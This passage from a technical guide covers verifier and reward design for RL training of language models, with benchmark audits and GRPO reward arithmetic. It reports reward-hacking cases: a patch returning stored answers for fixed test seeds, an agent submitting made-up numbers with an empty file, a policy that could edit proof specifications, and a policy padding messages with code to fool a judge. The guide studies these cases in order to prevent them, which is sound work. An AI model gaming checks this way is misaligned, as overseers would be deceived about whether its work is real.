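| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
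| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, since a patch can differ from the real fix on an unusual input and still be a reasonable solution. The bottom row is closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the real fix but gets far more attempts. The sample is narrow. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset and dropped one whose real fix failed, so all of them come from 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects.

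An attack shows what the tests permit, but not what a model submits when it is trying to fix the bug. Rajan therefore also examined 5,016 recorded attempts that other researchers had used to fine-tune a coding agent, keeping each one because its patch passed the tests. Among 873 patches that Rajan could run and compare, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the real fix on an input described in the bug report. A language model, with no human labelling, judged 60 of these to be wrong fixes and most of the rest to be harmless, for example because only the order of the output differed. By that count, 6.9% of the 873 patches were wrong, or between 6.4% and 10.5% depending on how a second model's review is counted. The same method gave 5.4% of 485 patches in a second training set and 2.3% of 384 in a third.

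One of the rewarded patches checked for the tests' fixed random seeds and returned stored answers. Choosing new seeds for each grading run would have prevented this.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Language models can add tests to a weak test suite at almost no expense, but Rajan found that most of these new tests were wrong. Of 105 model-written tests that ran properly, 65 (61.9%) rejected the real fix. The faults included wrong import paths and a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour. A model acting as judge didn't catch enough of the wrong tests. It made 61 claims, checkable by running the code, that a new test would accept the real fix and reject a particular wrong patch, and only 31 of them were right.

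The test-writing experiment covered only 11 tasks, but little evidence is needed to justify the rule that follows from it. A developer should run each new test on both the correct program and the wrong one, and keep the test only if the correct program passes and the wrong one fails. Rajan later used this rule to obtain working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the agent's training data.

Tests written by people reject correct programs as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests demanded implementation details that the description didn't mention. One test imported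 a function by a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

OpenAI picked problems to audit that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500.

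OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it a few months later and withdrew the recommendation. In the audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

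Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, and the team changed 391 tasks and discarded 89. Whenever they edited an instruction in response to a reported fault, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the real fix wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The same procedure would expose the missing `Fraction` requirement in the dice function, because some programmers would return a decimal.

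But when Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, 23 still accepted a wrong patch. The figures from these audits measure different things and have different denominators.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by an automated filter | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 were broken |
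| Dan and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 | 66% repaired or discarded, including 223 with changes only to grading files |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 of 642, after the repair | 23% accepted a wrong patch |

### Final states and tool calls

An agent with tools can send messages, edit files or change a database. A final-state check examines the environment after the agent stops. Suppose an agent has to open one issue in a project tracker, with the title "Dice" and the text "3/4", and leave everything else alone. A verifier that only checks whether such an issue exists would also accept an agent that created it twice or overwrote an older one. A better verifier saves a copy of the tracker's contents beforehand and checks that the only difference afterwards is one new issue with the right title and text. It should read the contents from the tracker itself, because the agent's closing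 message may be wrong.

Reaching the right state may not be enough if the task also requires certain steps. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. Each agent had to read some files, look at existing issues, create one issue and a report, check the result and finish with a short JSON message. Of 1,879 runs with a known result, 318 reached the correct state but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final message, and 311 had skipped some of the required reading. The prompt supplied the exact text for the issue and the report, so an agent could produce both without reading anything. The verifier has to check the log of executed actions if the developer cares about those steps, but requiring them when the developer doesn't care adds false negatives.

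Gupta also wrote a second checker that shared no scoring code with the first, and the two agreed on all 1,879 runs. This is good evidence against a programming mistake in the scoring. But both checkers used the same recorded observations, so any error in the recording would have affected both equally.

A verifier can check a tool call before it has any effect. A schema lists the fields a call must contain and their types, so a call to a dice simulator might need a whole number called `sides`. A call with 60 sides fits that schema as well as one with 6, so the verifier also has to check values. Ray's experiment with faulty tool calls showed how many get through without that check. But comparing every argument with one stored call can be too strict, because an agent might reasonably leave out an optional argument whose default is already right. When several calls would work, the verifier can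 run the submitted one in a test environment and check the result.

Files that an agent submits need the same care. In one of Thaman's tasks, the visible checker required only a report containing three decimal numbers and a file for the trained model. An agent made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. The hidden grader detected this by recomputing the results.

Rajan describes a way to find such gaps with few resources. The method is to damage correct output files in known ways, for instance by scaling the numbers or deleting values, and send them to the grader. The graders for 5 of 40 scientific tasks accepted at least one clearly wrong file. One grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table whose other important column was blank. In a separate, earlier test on 61 tasks, an agent had an hour per task to look for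 exploits and found none, even though the tasks included four of the five with faulty graders.

### Instructions that a program can check

Some requirements on ordinary writing are also easy to check. A program can count words, look for a keyword or test whether a reply contains exactly five numbers, but it can't tell as easily whether the reply is any good. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt contained only a question, the model wrote an explanation that language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which received full credit from the constraint checker and a rating of 2 from the judges.

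Training on such a checker makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts with one to five constraints each. The reward was the share of constraints the reply satisfied. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow such constraints, the average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

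Their correction, called CALIF, uses a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The copy sees the request without its constraints, and the software calculates how probable it finds the policy's reply, as an average log-probability per token, $\ell$. A bare list of numbers is an improbable reply to a question, so it scores low. Rewarding high probability directly didn't work, because the policy learned to repeat predictable phrases. CALIF instead sets two limits in advance from the original model's own replies. The lower limit, $\ell_0$, is the score of a reply that it wrote with the constraints, and the upper limit, $\ell_1$, is the score of one that it wrote without them. If $v$ is the share of constraints satisfied, the reward is

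$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The list of five numbers would probably still earn 1, while a proper explanation containing five numbers would earn 1.1. In a group of eight replies with two explanations, two lists and four replies that earn 0, plain GRPO would give the explanations an advantage of +1.09 and the lists +0.90. With four explanations and four lists, the explanations would get +1 and the lists −1. The small bonus therefore matters most once the policy reliably satisfies the constraints.

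| Training | Constraint score (0–100) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint checker alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved reply quality but lost more than half of the gain in constraint scores. Some of the lost gain was presumably worthless, since a reply like the list of numbers counts towards that score. The policy also did better than its untrained version in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 14 of 45 for the ordinary reward. But probability is only a proxy for quality, and the upper limit adds false negatives, because a good reply gets no reward if the original model gives it a very high probability. Language models also supplied the quality ratings.

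### Proofs

Tests cover a finite number of inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover all of them. The programmer, or the policy, writes a program for a language such as Dafny together with a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. A verification tool then works out everything that has to be true for the program to meet its specification and tries to prove each item. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that searches a list `a` for a number `x` and returns a position `i`. Its specification has three requirements:

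1. The position `i` is between 0 and the length of the list.
2. If `i` is less than the length, the number at that position is `x`. (If `i` equals the length, the program is reporting "not found".)
3. `x` doesn't occur anywhere before position `i`.

In Dafny, each requirement takes one line. For example, the rule about the number at position `i` is `ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x`. If the specification left out the rule about earlier positions, Dafny would certify a program that always returns the length of the list and so never finds `x`.

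A policy that can edit the specification could therefore earn the reward by deleting the requirement about earlier positions. It could also tell the tool to assume what the tool was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues block both routes with an integrity audit that overrides the tool's verdict. Its specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. Its proof check searches for unproved assumptions, axioms, lemmas accepted without proof and commands that exclude part of the program from verification, and allows only those that the task's author put there.

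The scores make cheating less profitable than an honest failure.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Full proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Something assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

By these numbers, changing the specification still scores better than submitting nothing, so the deterrent depends on the policy being able to make an honest attempt. It evidently could in training. On SWE-Proof, which turns bug reports from real projects into formal specifications, training raised the share of held-out tasks with a fully verified solution from 56.3% to 100%. When the agent also had to supply a patch for the real project, 72.5% of its patches passed the project's own hidden tests, up from 59.6% before training. The proof covers only a formal model of the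 bug, so a patch for the real project can still be wrong.

The same gap exists in mathematics. Lean is a language for formal proofs whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. Gupta and Joshi note that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a person or a model has to translate the original problem into that statement. They cite an audit of five formal benchmarks, which reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were so weak that they were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove. A careless translation of the dice problem might leave out the dice and state only that 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of that.

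## Turning verdicts into a single reward

The verifier can produce several results for one rollout, such as its parse status, whether the answer matched and how many tests passed. GRPO needs them combined into one number.

| Scheme | Rule | Useful when | What it can reward by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 | The policy sometimes succeeds | Lucky guesses |
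| Partial credit | The share of tests or steps completed | The task has separate parts | Doing only the easy parts |
| Format bonus | A little extra for valid format | The policy rarely uses the format | Well-formatted wrong answers |
| Format gate | 0 without valid format, even if the answer is right | The policy usually uses the format | Lucky guesses in the right format |
| Penalty | A negative reward for unwanted behaviour | The behaviour is clearly wrong | Avoiding the attempt |

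With the strict parser from the dice problem, a plain 0 or 1 already includes a format gate.

If a reward scheme has only two values, their size makes no difference to GRPO. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance, uses 1 and −1, and the Tülu team used 10 and 0. GRPO's normalisation turns either pair into the same advantages as 1 and 0. With a third value, the relative sizes of the gaps between values affect the advantages.

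### Why a small format bonus can have a large effect

Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and adds 0.1 for a valid box. The table compares two groups of eight rollouts.

| Group | Rewards | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct and 4 wrong, all boxed | 1.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| 8 wrong, 4 of them boxed | 0.1 and 0 | 0.05 | +1 and −1 | +0.05 and −0.05 |

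The second group pushes the policy towards boxing its answer as strongly as the first group pushes it towards solving the problem. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the wrong reasoning in the four boxed outputs also becomes more probable. A bonus of 0.001 would have practically the same effect.

The weight does matter when correctness also varies within the group. If two rollouts are correct and boxed, two are wrong and boxed, and four are wrong and unboxed, their advantages are +1.73, −0.43 and −0.65. The bonus makes only a small difference between the wrong answers. A reward's weight therefore limits its influence only when another reward also varies within the group. On the hardest prompts, where every answer is wrong, the format bonus determines the whole update.

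A penalty can do the same damage. Suppose two rollouts give the correct answer, 3/4, without a box, and six give the wrong answer, 1/2, in a box. If the reward is −1 for a missing box and 0 for a boxed wrong answer, the correct rollouts get an advantage of −1.73 and the wrong ones get +0.58. The 0.1 bonus produces the same advantages. A format gate gives all eight rollouts a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group but isn't pushed away from the right answer.

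*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, found that giving −1 for breaking the required format hurt performance compared with rewarding correctness alone. Many base models could not follow the format at first, and even Qwen-2.5-7B, which could, did worse later in training. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to take actions to inspect long videos. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to guess an answer immediately, because attempting an action risked a format error.

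A format bonus may also be unnecessary. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) gave 1 for a matching answer inside the required tags and 0 for everything else, and the model soon learned the format. This probably worked because the prompt already led the untrained model to use the tags often. When a policy rarely produces the format, a bonus can help briefly. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, a reward for format alone improved performance as much as a correctness reward for about the first 15 of 100 steps, then barely improved it further. A developer who uses a format bonus should therefore remove it once most outputs parse.

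### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise the rewards before adding them. With two rewards, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i}-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i}-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights, and each mean and standard deviation is calculated from one reward's values within the group. A reward that doesn't vary within the group contributes nothing. With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.1 for format, the group of eight wrong answers gets +0.1 and −0.1, while the group with four correct answers still gets +1 and −1.

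GDPO then normalises the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. This rescales both groups equally, so the ratio stays ten to one. But if almost every group in the batch contains only wrong answers, the rescaling makes the format advantages large again.

Dropping GRPO's division also preserves the ratio, but it did badly in Liu, Dong and colleagues' experiment with tool calls, in which they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method.

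| Method | Average accuracy | Outputs in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so without rescaling the format reward was perhaps too small to have much effect. *Two is better than one* (2026) also found that when rewards are added before being normalised, the one that varies more dominates. In its tests, accuracy peaked early and then drifted down with this method, but stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised separately. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweighted rewards by their variance for the same reason.

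When one reward is much easier to earn than another, weights aren't a reliable control, even if each reward is normalised separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the length reward's weight barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers changed the results much more, as their AIME scores show.

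| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination beat the original model's accuracy, but it also let more answers run long. A developer can apply the same condition to format by checking answers with a lenient parser and giving the bonus only to correct rollouts. A correct boxed answer then earns 1.1, a correct unboxed one earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0 with or without a box. Eight wrong answers would all earn 0, so they wouldn't push the model towards formatting.

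A reward that the policy has nearly mastered can also keep too much influence. If seven rollouts out of eight use the box, the eighth gets a format advantage of −2.65 before weighting. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the reward's batch average as a fraction of its range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\gamma = 1$, a format reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 5% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 40% keeps 60%. The method achieved higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, but each configuration had only one training run. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep a skill after the reward for that skill is discounted.

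### Partial credit

Partial credit can help when full success is rare, but it fails if the policy can earn credit for the easy parts without attempting the task. In the earlier example, the dice function that always returns 3/4 passes three of the five tests, so it would earn 0.6. If the other seven programs in its group passed no tests, it would get an advantage of +2.65.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences in partial credit. If seven programs pass 50 tests out of 100 and one passes 51, the one that passes 51 also gets an advantage of +2.65. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight always lies between 0.331 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that fractional rewards have no such lower limit. In its recommendation task, an item that one person out of 40 had named could get the same advantage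 as an item that all 40 had named. One training run with these rewards diverged, but another that also controlled length did not, so the paper treats the problem as a worst case. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in an update grows as the variance of the group's rewards shrinks.

Ma and colleagues designed their partial credit for program proofs so that a policy can't raise its score by choosing easier work. Before an episode, they count the statements that the verification tool must prove in each category, such as statements about the result or safety checks. If category $c$ has $N_c$ statements, of which $e_c$ remain unproved, the score is

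$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,\max(0,\,N_c-e_c)/N_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Suppose a task has four statements about the result, with a combined weight of 1, and two safety checks, with a combined weight of 0.5. A program that fails only one statement about the result scores (0.75 + 0.5)/1.5, or 0.83. Adding a trivial statement doesn't raise the score, because the counts are fixed. The tool reports no failed statements for a program that doesn't compile, which would otherwise score 1, so Ma and colleagues set its score to 0. They also add 2 for a complete proof. On DafnyBench, a set of programs to verify, this reward led to complete solutions on 93.5% of held-out tasks, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical settings.

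### Putting the outcomes in order

Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, their order matters more than their exact sizes. An honest failed attempt should never score below a malformed output, a refusal or a tampered check. A simple scheme for the dice problem is:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer in a valid box | 1 |
| Wrong answer in a valid box | 0 |
| Missing, malformed or conflicting boxes | 0 |
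| Refusal or empty output | 0 |
| Tampering with the verifier | −1, even if the answer is correct |
| Verifier crash | missing |

The ties at 0 are deliberate. A reward of −0.1 for malformed outputs would bring back the strong push towards correct format in groups with no correct answers. Training should push strongly against tampering, and the reward for tampering should replace the other rewards. If the verifier only subtracted 0.5 from a tampered pass, that rollout would still earn 0.5, which is more than an honest failure earns.

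Penalising wrong answers is risky if refusals score 0. In a group with five wrong answers at −1 and three refusals at 0, the refusals get an advantage of +1.29 and the attempts −0.77. That may suit a developer who wants the model to decline when unsure, but on the dice problem it teaches the policy not to try. Ma and colleagues penalise episodes with no submission because a policy that expects most attempts to score near zero might otherwise stop submitting. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a milder penalty for programming, with −0.25 for a missing code block, 0 for a program that fails to run and up to 1 for test results.

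Small extra penalties can make a better outcome score below a worse one. Ma and colleagues also subtract 0.25 for each turn without a valid action, so an honest partial proof worth 0.2 falls to −0.05 after one such turn, while a proof of a changed specification can score as high as 0. A developer can catch this by checking that the lowest possible total for each better outcome exceeds the highest possible total for each worse one.

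### Outputs cut off at the length limit

A truncated output may be a sound solution that needed more tokens or a loop that would never have ended. The verifier can score any answer already in the text, but the strict parser rejects truncated outputs, so the designer has to either penalise them or mask them, which removes them from the update. If a group has two correct answers, three wrong ones and three truncated outputs, masking leaves only the five complete answers in the update.

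| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score truncated outputs 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Leave them out of the group | +1.22 | −0.82 | no update |

*DAPO* made masking popular in March 2025, arguing that penalising sound reasoning for its length adds noise to the reward. Masking raised its model's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36. After another change brought the score to 38, a graded length penalty raised it to 41. The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and falls steadily to −1 at 20,480, the maximum length. *DAPO* gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers −1, so a correct answer at the maximum length scores 0, which is still higher than a short wrong one. If wrong answers scored 0, the two would tie. *DAPO* added its changes one after another, so the gains might differ in another order.

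Later work found that the value of masking depends on the length limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with increasing limits and compared masking with a negative reward at each stage. At 8,000 tokens, about 30% of outputs were initially truncated, and masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without masking did better on all four tests.

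| Test | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 |

Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the more concise answers that the penalty produced. The model trained without masking stayed ahead when they allowed 64,000 tokens at test time, so its lead did not depend on a tight token limit.

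Masking removes the penalty for never finishing. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that it helped with an 8,000-token limit but tended to lengthen responses with a 20,000-token limit. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports no benefit and more truncated outputs, perhaps because many were repetitive, and its developers went back to a negative reward. Results at short limits are mixed too. In one run in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which had an 8,000-token limit, about 40% of early responses were truncated and scored 0. Accuracy on the completed responses fell sharply for 100 steps. Masking prevented the fall, but Liu, Yang and colleagues note that the Skywork team found no clear overall benefit.

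A developer can choose between the two treatments by sampling truncated rollouts and letting the policy continue them under a higher limit. If many finish correctly, masking or a higher limit makes sense. If most keep repeating the same text, a penalty is better.

### When there is no verdict

If the verifier crashes or the sandbox fails to start, the reward should be recorded as missing, just as a failed comparison should return "no verdict". Suppose the policy solves the dice problem in all eight rollouts, but four are graded on a broken machine. Scoring those four as 0 gives them an advantage of −1 and the other four +1, even though all eight solutions are equally good and the group should have given no training signal.

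Random crashes do less harm. If a random 5% of rollouts crash and are scored as 0, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong outputs shrinks by 5%, under the formula Gupta and Joshi use for verifier errors. But crashes are often not random, because correct programs may take longer or use more memory than programs that exit early.

If the verifier reaches no verdict, it should first retry the same stored output on another machine. If there is still no verdict and the output didn't cause the failure, the training software can calculate the group's mean and standard deviation from the remaining rollouts, provided there are at least two. It has to remove the missing value explicitly, because a single "not a number" entry would spread through the mean to every advantage in the group. An output that causes the failure, for instance with an infinite loop, should still score 0.

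Storage formats can erase the difference between a crash and a wrong answer. In Prime Intellect's verifiers library, a rollout's reward can be empty while the program runs, but the saved output requires a number. The library records errors in a separate, optional field, and a developer who discards it may no longer be able to tell the two apart.

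## Testing the verifier before training

A developer can find many of the errors described so far before training starts, when fixing them doesn't mean discarding a trained model. It makes sense to begin with tests that need no human labels, because the bugs they expose would otherwise fill the sample that someone later reads by hand.

### Known right and wrong answers

The developer should first submit every reference answer to the verifier in the same way as a rollout. For the dice problem, that means submitting a whole response that ends in `\boxed{3/4}`, since passing 3/4 directly to the comparison would skip the parser. After this check, Zhang and colleagues have a person inspect how strict and complete each verifier is. In programming tasks, the reference solution should pass several times in a row, because a test that depends on timing or random numbers can pass once by luck.

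If a reference answer fails its own verifier, something is wrong with the answer, the parser or the comparison. A pass doesn't show that the reference answer is correct, because a wrong one would pass too. Another useful test is to run each reference answer through the verifier for a different question. Almost all of these checks should fail, and any that pass should come from questions that share an answer.

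Next come edited answers. A script can apply edits with a known effect to every reference answer, as in Xin's audit of mathematics verifiers.

| Final answer | What the edit does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}}` | Changes the notation | reward 1 |
| `\boxed{27/36}` | Multiplies top and bottom by 9 | reward 1 |
| `\boxed{3/4. }` | Adds a full stop and a space | reward 1 |
| `\boxed{4/3}` | Swaps top and bottom | reward 0, parsed |
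| `\boxed{0.751}` | Adds a digit | reward 0, parsed |
| `\boxed{3/4}` and `\boxed{1/4}` | Adds another answer | reward 0, conflicting answers |
| `\boxed{75%}` | Breaks the contract but keeps the value | reward 0, malformed |

The test should compare the parse status as well as the reward, because a parser that crashed whenever it found a second box would also give the conflicting answers no reward, but for the wrong reason. Automatic edits can also fail to produce a wrong answer. Changing the sign makes every answer wrong except 0.

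### Outputs that don't attempt the task

The verifier should give no reward to an empty response, an empty box, a single punctuation mark or a copy of the prompt. The dice prompt contains an empty `\boxed{}`, so copying it earns nothing. But if a developer added `\boxed{1/2}` to the prompt as a format example, a lenient parser might reward a copied prompt on every question whose answer is 1/2.

A constant answer will sometimes be right, so the developer should measure how much reward a policy could earn by always giving the most common reference answer. The equivalent test for an agent is to run an episode in which it does nothing. The agent should fail unless the environment starts in the required state.

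These tests are especially important when the judge is a language model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers an average of 80.6% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o.

### Two verifiers on the same outputs

The developer can then run two verifiers on a batch of real rollouts and read every case where they disagree. Ray recommends comparing a permissive version with a stricter one. A disagreement means that at least one verifier is wrong or that the two implement different specifications.

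There may be few disagreements to read. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 24,998 groups of eight rollouts with four rule-based verifiers and recalculated the GRPO advantages under each. Even the two verifiers that differed most disagreed on the sign of an advantage in only 0.83% of groups (about 200).

That low rate doesn't show that the four verifiers were right, because similar programs can make the same mistakes. Xin found larger disagreements between the rules and a language model trained to verify answers. A second verifier is likely to reveal more mistakes when its method differs more from the first one's.

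### Labelling real outputs by hand

Some errors will remain after these tests, and the training reward won't reveal them, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same reward of 1 as a right one. Somebody has to check correctness separately, because the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect these wrong answers (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026, *Verifier Errors in RLVR*).

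The developer should sample outputs from the policy that will be trained, using the training prompts, temperature and token limit. People should then label these outputs without seeing the verifier's verdicts. False positives occur only among accepted outputs and false negatives only among rejected ones, so it is efficient to sample the two sets separately and scale up the results.

Suppose the verifier accepts 3,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people label 300 from each set.

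| Verdict | Outputs | Errors in 300 labels | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,000 | 3 wrong answers | 30 |
| Rejected | 7,000 | 15 correct answers | 350 |

The policy therefore produced about 3,000 − 30 + 350 = 3,320 correct outputs and 6,680 wrong ones. The estimated false-negative rate is 350/3,320, or 10.5%, and the estimated false-positive rate is 30/6,680, or 0.4%. Pooling the 600 labels would give the wrong rates because the sample overrepresents accepted outputs.

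Human labellers also make mistakes, so two people should label some of the same outputs. In Xin's study, two people labelled 5,556 rollouts and agreed on all 200 that both had labelled. Xin says this is more agreement than expected for a task with ambiguous cases. Xin recommends that future annotators work without seeing each other's labels and settle disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance.

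Labels also show what to repair. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tasks in which an audit of 16 samples per task predicted which test suites would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of those rewards.

### When a verifier ranks outputs in the wrong order

If the verifier gives partial credit, the developer also needs to know whether better outputs get higher scores. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on explanations of access-control decisions. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to name the features that determined the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and calculate exactly how good an explanation is.

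Before training, the researchers wrote explanations of known quality for 60 cases. Some were accurate, some were incomplete, and others listed irrelevant features. They then measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. If the verifier's score and the true reward are always 0 or 1, the selection error is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

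A verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, about the same as a coin toss, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. Another, which checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, had a selection error of 0.208, because adding irrelevant features to an explanation never lowered its score. It also gave explanations more credit on average than they deserved.

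These measurements indicated what would go wrong in training. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the optimistic verifier, the model's score on new cases ended at 0.940, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one example from late in training, the model named eight features when only three determined the decision. With the verifier that checked only the decision, 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal because every rollout got full reward.

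The evidence comes from one narrow family of tasks. Arunkumar and colleagues also needed a short trial run to see how often rewards would all be equal. The size of the damage varied too much between replications to predict.

### How Gaia2's developers tested their verifier

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) evaluated their verifier with both artificial tests and human labels. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents use email, a calendar and other apps on a simulated phone. The verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference sequence. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's identifier, uses a language model to judge free text, and checks the actions' order and timing.

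The researchers first altered the reference actions in ways known to preserve or spoil a solution, and checked whether the verifier gave the right verdicts. For instance, it should reject a reply to the wrong email but accept two independent actions in swapped order. These tests are quick to repeat, but as Froger and colleagues acknowledge, they catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and the altered sequences may not resemble a real agent's behaviour.

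They therefore labelled 450 sequences from real agents by hand and compared the verifier with a language model that judged whole sequences alone.

| Measure | Gaia2's verifier | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that matched the human label | 98% | 72% |
| Accepted sequences that were correct | 99% | 53% |
| Correct sequences that were accepted | 95% | 83% |

These percentages imply that roughly 310 of the 450 sequences were failures. Gaia2's verifier accepted one or two of them, and the language model accepted about 100.

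During reinforcement learning, the policy still learned to exploit an early version of the verifier. In search tasks, only the final message to the user counts, so the whole reward can depend on the language model's judgement of one text. The policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code, and the judge accepted it although it contained no useful answer. Adding the same check on message style to every task stopped the exploit in later experiments. The high accuracy in the table may have been measured on the repaired verifier. In any case, agents that had never been rewarded for such messages would probably have written few of them, so a sample of their outputs could easily have missed the problem.

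### How much a sample proves

Finding no errors doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If a verifier accepts a share $p$ of wrong outputs, the chance that it rejects all of $n$ independent wrong outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Wrong outputs tested, none accepted | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate |
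|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

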